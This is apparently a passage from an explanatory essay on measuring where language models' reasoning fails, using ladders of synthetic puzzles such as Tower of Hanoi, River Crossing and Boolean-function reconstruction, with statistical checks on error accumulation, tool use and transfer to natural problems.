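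In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four when all the puzzles were solvable. These puzzles have a simple solution. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips without ever separating an actor from their agent. The hardest setting was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few valid solutions, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini also had little trouble with boats for two, the size that Shojaee and colleagues used for three pairs, so the early collapse they cite may have been a weakness of the models they tested.

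These objections don't explain away the failure on Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, though its cause is a separate question. Two groups found the failure with different models, and it persisted when the model could answer in short pieces.

### The shape of the curve

If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.98, the product rule gives accuracies of 0.96, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.72 at 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. The overseer can therefore predict a rung's accuracy by squaring the accuracy of the rung with half as many steps.

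Suppose accuracy on the ladder's rungs is 0.96, 0.92, 0.85 and then 0.30 at 16 steps. With 200 problems per rung, the 0.85 has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Independent errors at a constant rate would therefore put accuracy at 16 steps roughly between 0.64 and 0.81, so they can't explain 0.30.

A result above the predicted curve suggests that errors are concentrated in some of the problems. This clustering can also hide an error rate that rises with the number of steps. A good fit therefore shows only that accumulated errors could explain the fall in accuracy.

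The same check works on Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves. Suppose its true accuracy there was only 89%, about the lowest value compatible with 25 correct answers in 25 attempts. A constant error rate would then give 38% accuracy on the 255 moves for eight disks, but its actual accuracy was near zero. The position of the first wrong move also suggests a higher error rate on the taller stack. An error every 40 to 50 moves is a rate of 2% to 2.5% per move, compared with at most about 0.4% on five disks.

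Shojaee and colleagues also point out that the first wrong move came at about move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. They see this as a sign that the models apply their strategies inconsistently. This is weak evidence, because the position of the first error varies a lot even when the error rate is constant. Averaging 25 attempts would estimate the typical position only to within about 40%.

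*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a cleaner ladder, in which the puzzle always has ten disks and only the number of opening moves the model must write changes. The disk labels are shuffled, so a memorised solution doesn't help. Accuracy collapsed again as the number of moves grew, but the results fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. The paper concludes that these errors, not a failure of reasoning, caused the collapse.

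The two sets of results are compatible. The error rate per move may stay about the same for a fixed number of disks, but adding disks makes the solution longer and gives the model a larger position to track.

### Other explanations for a steep fall

If a fall is steeper than the product rule predicts, the overseer has several possible causes to consider.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| A full answer is too long, or the model stops early | Count the tokens it needs, and ask for it in pieces |
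| Some problems are impossible, or the checker is wrong | Solve every problem with a second program before testing the model |
| Another property changes on the higher rungs | Vary that property alone |
| The model's random choice of tokens causes slips | Make it always choose the most likely token (temperature zero) |
| The model loses track of the current state | Supply the correct state and ask for one step |
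| The model doesn't know the method | Supply the method |
| The model remembers answers to the lower rungs | Change the names or numbers on those rungs |
| The higher rungs need a kind of step that the lower ones don't | Test that step in a short problem |

Some of these tests rule out less than they seem to. At temperature zero, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, and Shojaee and colleagues conclude that random sampling is not the main cause. But the model's most probable move can also be wrong, so accumulated errors could still explain the collapse.

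*LEAD* (2026) separates errors in choosing a move from errors in tracking the position. The prompt includes the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and the model writes down the position after every move. A wrong move from a correct position is an error in choosing, while a right move followed by a wrong position is an error in tracking. In another condition, the model receives only the current position and writes one move and the next position. If a model does this reliably with ten disks but can't write out the full solution, its trouble is with the length of the task, since the puzzle is the same size in both conditions.

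Familiar problems on the lower rungs can make the curve look steeper than it should, because the model does better on them than its skill at the method alone would produce. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, replaced the numbers in arithmetic word problems with other small numbers and kept the steps of the calculation the same. On GSM8K, the models' accuracy fell by 12 to 26 percentage points. On MAWPS and MultiArith, whose problems are shorter and more regular, most scores stayed near or above 98%.

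Part of the fall on GSM8K may come from Barker and colleagues starting with problems that a model had already solved. A model that solves every problem 90% of the time would drop from 100% to about 90% on a second attempt at the problems it had solved, even if the numbers stayed the same.

On the savings ladder, a new kind of step appears partway up. With the tiered rate (10% below $3,000 and 8% above), the balance first passes $3,000 at the end of year five, so the lower rate first applies in year six. A model trained on accounts that run for up to three years has had no training in applying it. If accuracy drops between five and seven years, the overseer can start an account at $4,000 and ask for the balance one year later. If the model fails this short problem, it has not learned to apply the lower rate, and the length of the account did not cause the drop.

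### Rebuilding a Boolean function

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a ladder of problems in which the calculation gets longer but the method stays the same. The model has to reconstruct a Boolean function, which takes 0s and 1s as inputs and returns 0 or 1. The function adds up a series of terms and returns 1 if the total is odd. Each term multiplies a switch bit by three of 12 other bits, so it is 1 only if all four bits are 1.

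The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of inputs with the function's output for each. It must find the next term, whose switch is on in every row, while the switches of all later terms are off. Suppose the only known term uses switch 1 and bits 1, 2 and 3, and all four are 1 in a particular row. The known term contributes 1. If the function's output for that row is 0, the new term must also be 1, because 1 + 1 is even. All three of its bits must therefore be 1 in that row, which rules out every candidate that uses a bit that is 0 there.

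With more known terms, the model has to cancel more contributions in each row, but it doesn't need more rows and the method stays the same. There are 220 ways to choose three bits from 12, so a guess is right less than 0.5% of the time.

Koplow and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with and without a tool for running code.

| Known terms | Sol, no tool | Opus, no tool | Sol, with tool | Opus, with tool |
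|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Another four of Sol's attempts ended in server errors. Smaller Qwen models without the tool were close to guessing by 31 known terms. With the tool, the versions that reason at length stayed accurate on deeper problems, but the others still got worse with depth.

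Koplow and colleagues call the fall in accuracy without tools a collapse, but the product rule can roughly account for it. If Opus's true accuracy with 15 terms is 60% and each known term counts as a step, its accuracy with 127 terms should be about 1%. Sol's ten correct answers in ten attempts are compatible with a true accuracy of 74%, which would give about 8% with 127 terms. With only ten attempts at the lowest rung, we can't tell whether the error rate per term also rises with the number of terms.

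To find out why the tool helped, the researchers let two of the smaller models solve a problem with 31 known terms by running code. They then switched off code execution and gave each model new data for the next term. Each model still had the working program in its prompt and could revise its answer three times. Accuracy never exceeded 0.4%, no better than guessing. The program didn't help these models unless something else ran it, much as the written algorithm didn't help with Tower of Hanoi.

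### Whether the tool removed a limit of learned structure

In the Boolean experiment, the limit was mainly in execution. A correct program gives the answer for 255 terms as well as for 15, so a model that can write one has a rule that covers the deeper problems. But it couldn't carry out the rule by itself without making a mistake.

Success with a tool doesn't always mean the model could in principle have solved the problem without one, because a tool can change the task. Here a program could try all 220 candidates and keep the one that fits every row. A model that writes such a program finds the right answer without working out the term by reasoning.

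A model that answers with a program may be recalling it from training. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Writing out the 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000 tokens. But the training data probably contain many programs for this puzzle, so writing one shows little about how a model would handle an unfamiliar puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues give this as a reason for not allowing tools. They compare their tests to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see what the students understand.

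Unlike the teacher, the overseer needs a correct answer, so the ladder should allow the same tools that the model will have when it attempts the target. If accuracy still collapses with a tool, the cause is more likely to be a missing rule or method than slips in execution, and the overseer can read the program to find out. In the savings example, a program that applies 10% to every balance would be right on all the training rungs and wrong from year six.

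A tool can't help with a step that nobody has turned into a calculation. A program can run the model's equation for the savings account over any number of years, but it won't reveal whether the model misread the contract when writing that equation.

### From a ladder to a natural problem

Generated problems usually share one format, and a model may not recognise the same procedure in another. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, tested this with planning problems. In one, getting a lawnmower out takes 5 minutes. Checking the fuel (5 minutes) and checking the parts (15 minutes) can then happen at the same time. After that, starting the mower takes 5 minutes and mowing takes 60. The shortest possible time is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes, the length of the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another.

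The researchers wrote every problem as ordinary text, as a network of steps listed in symbols, and as code with its input. They trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one form and tested them on all three. Training on networks or code usually produced high accuracy on new problems in the same form, but it didn't reliably help with the text versions. A Qwen model trained only on networks tended to add up all the times in the text, which would give 90 minutes for the lawn.

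In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen models on 802 simpler problems and tested them on more complex ones in the same form. Accuracy fell as complexity rose, but nearly every training method improved accuracy on the harder problems. Transfer between forms was often close to zero or negative, and the researchers conclude that it is harder for current models than transfer to more complex problems. They didn't train larger models, which already did reasonably well on these tasks.

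A savings ladder that uses one sentence template tests only the easier kind of transfer, to longer problems in the same form. A model could pass the nine-year rung and fail on a real account because the account's terms are spread over four pages of a contract. The overseer can check for this by rewriting some problems from each rung in the target's form and comparing the model's accuracy on the two versions.

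Training on generated problems can still help if training on natural ones follows. With the same training budget, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 78% on the text problems after training on networks and then text, 70% after training on text alone, and 43% after training on text and then networks.

Natural problems also differ from generated ones in more than form. *LogicGraph* (2026), a set of generated logic problems, acknowledges that real reasoning often involves ambiguity and uncertain evidence, which its generator leaves out. Shojaee and colleagues likewise describe their puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning.

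*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) uses a ladder to estimate where models will fail on natural data. The ladder varies how far ahead a model has to look in a network and how many branches the network has. The researchers measured the same two properties in large real networks, such as ConceptNet, which links everyday concepts. For a collection of mathematical proofs, they counted the steps instead. Most questions about whether two points in a real network are connected were simple by these measures, but some networks had thousands of branches, far beyond the range in which the models succeeded.

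That estimate assumes that a natural problem is about as hard as a generated one with the same measurements. It is hard to find a study that used a synthetic ladder to predict a model's results on natural hard problems and then checked the prediction, though one may exist.

An overseer with some solved natural problems can run a small version of this test:

1. Estimate which rung each problem belongs to, without looking at how the model does on it.
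2. Write down the accuracy that the ladder predicts.
3. Run the model on the problems and compare.

If the ladder predicts an 80% success rate on 50 natural problems, the model should solve about 40, give or take 6. If it solves only 25, either the ladder leaves out something that makes the natural problems harder, or the overseer has placed them on the wrong rungs.

### Later models

Even if a failure on the ladder is well established, it applies only to the model tested, with the training data, tools and token limit it had at the time. The best scores on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC grid puzzles, rose from 3% in May 2025 to over 90% in July 2026. Developers changed both their training data and their methods in that time, so the rise can't show whether the puzzles were already inside the training structure of the 2025 models, which may have failed to use what they had learned,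 or whether later training data brought the puzzles inside it. In either case, an overseer who used a 2025 ladder result to judge a 2026 model would have risked a false alarm, so each new model needs a new run of the ladder.
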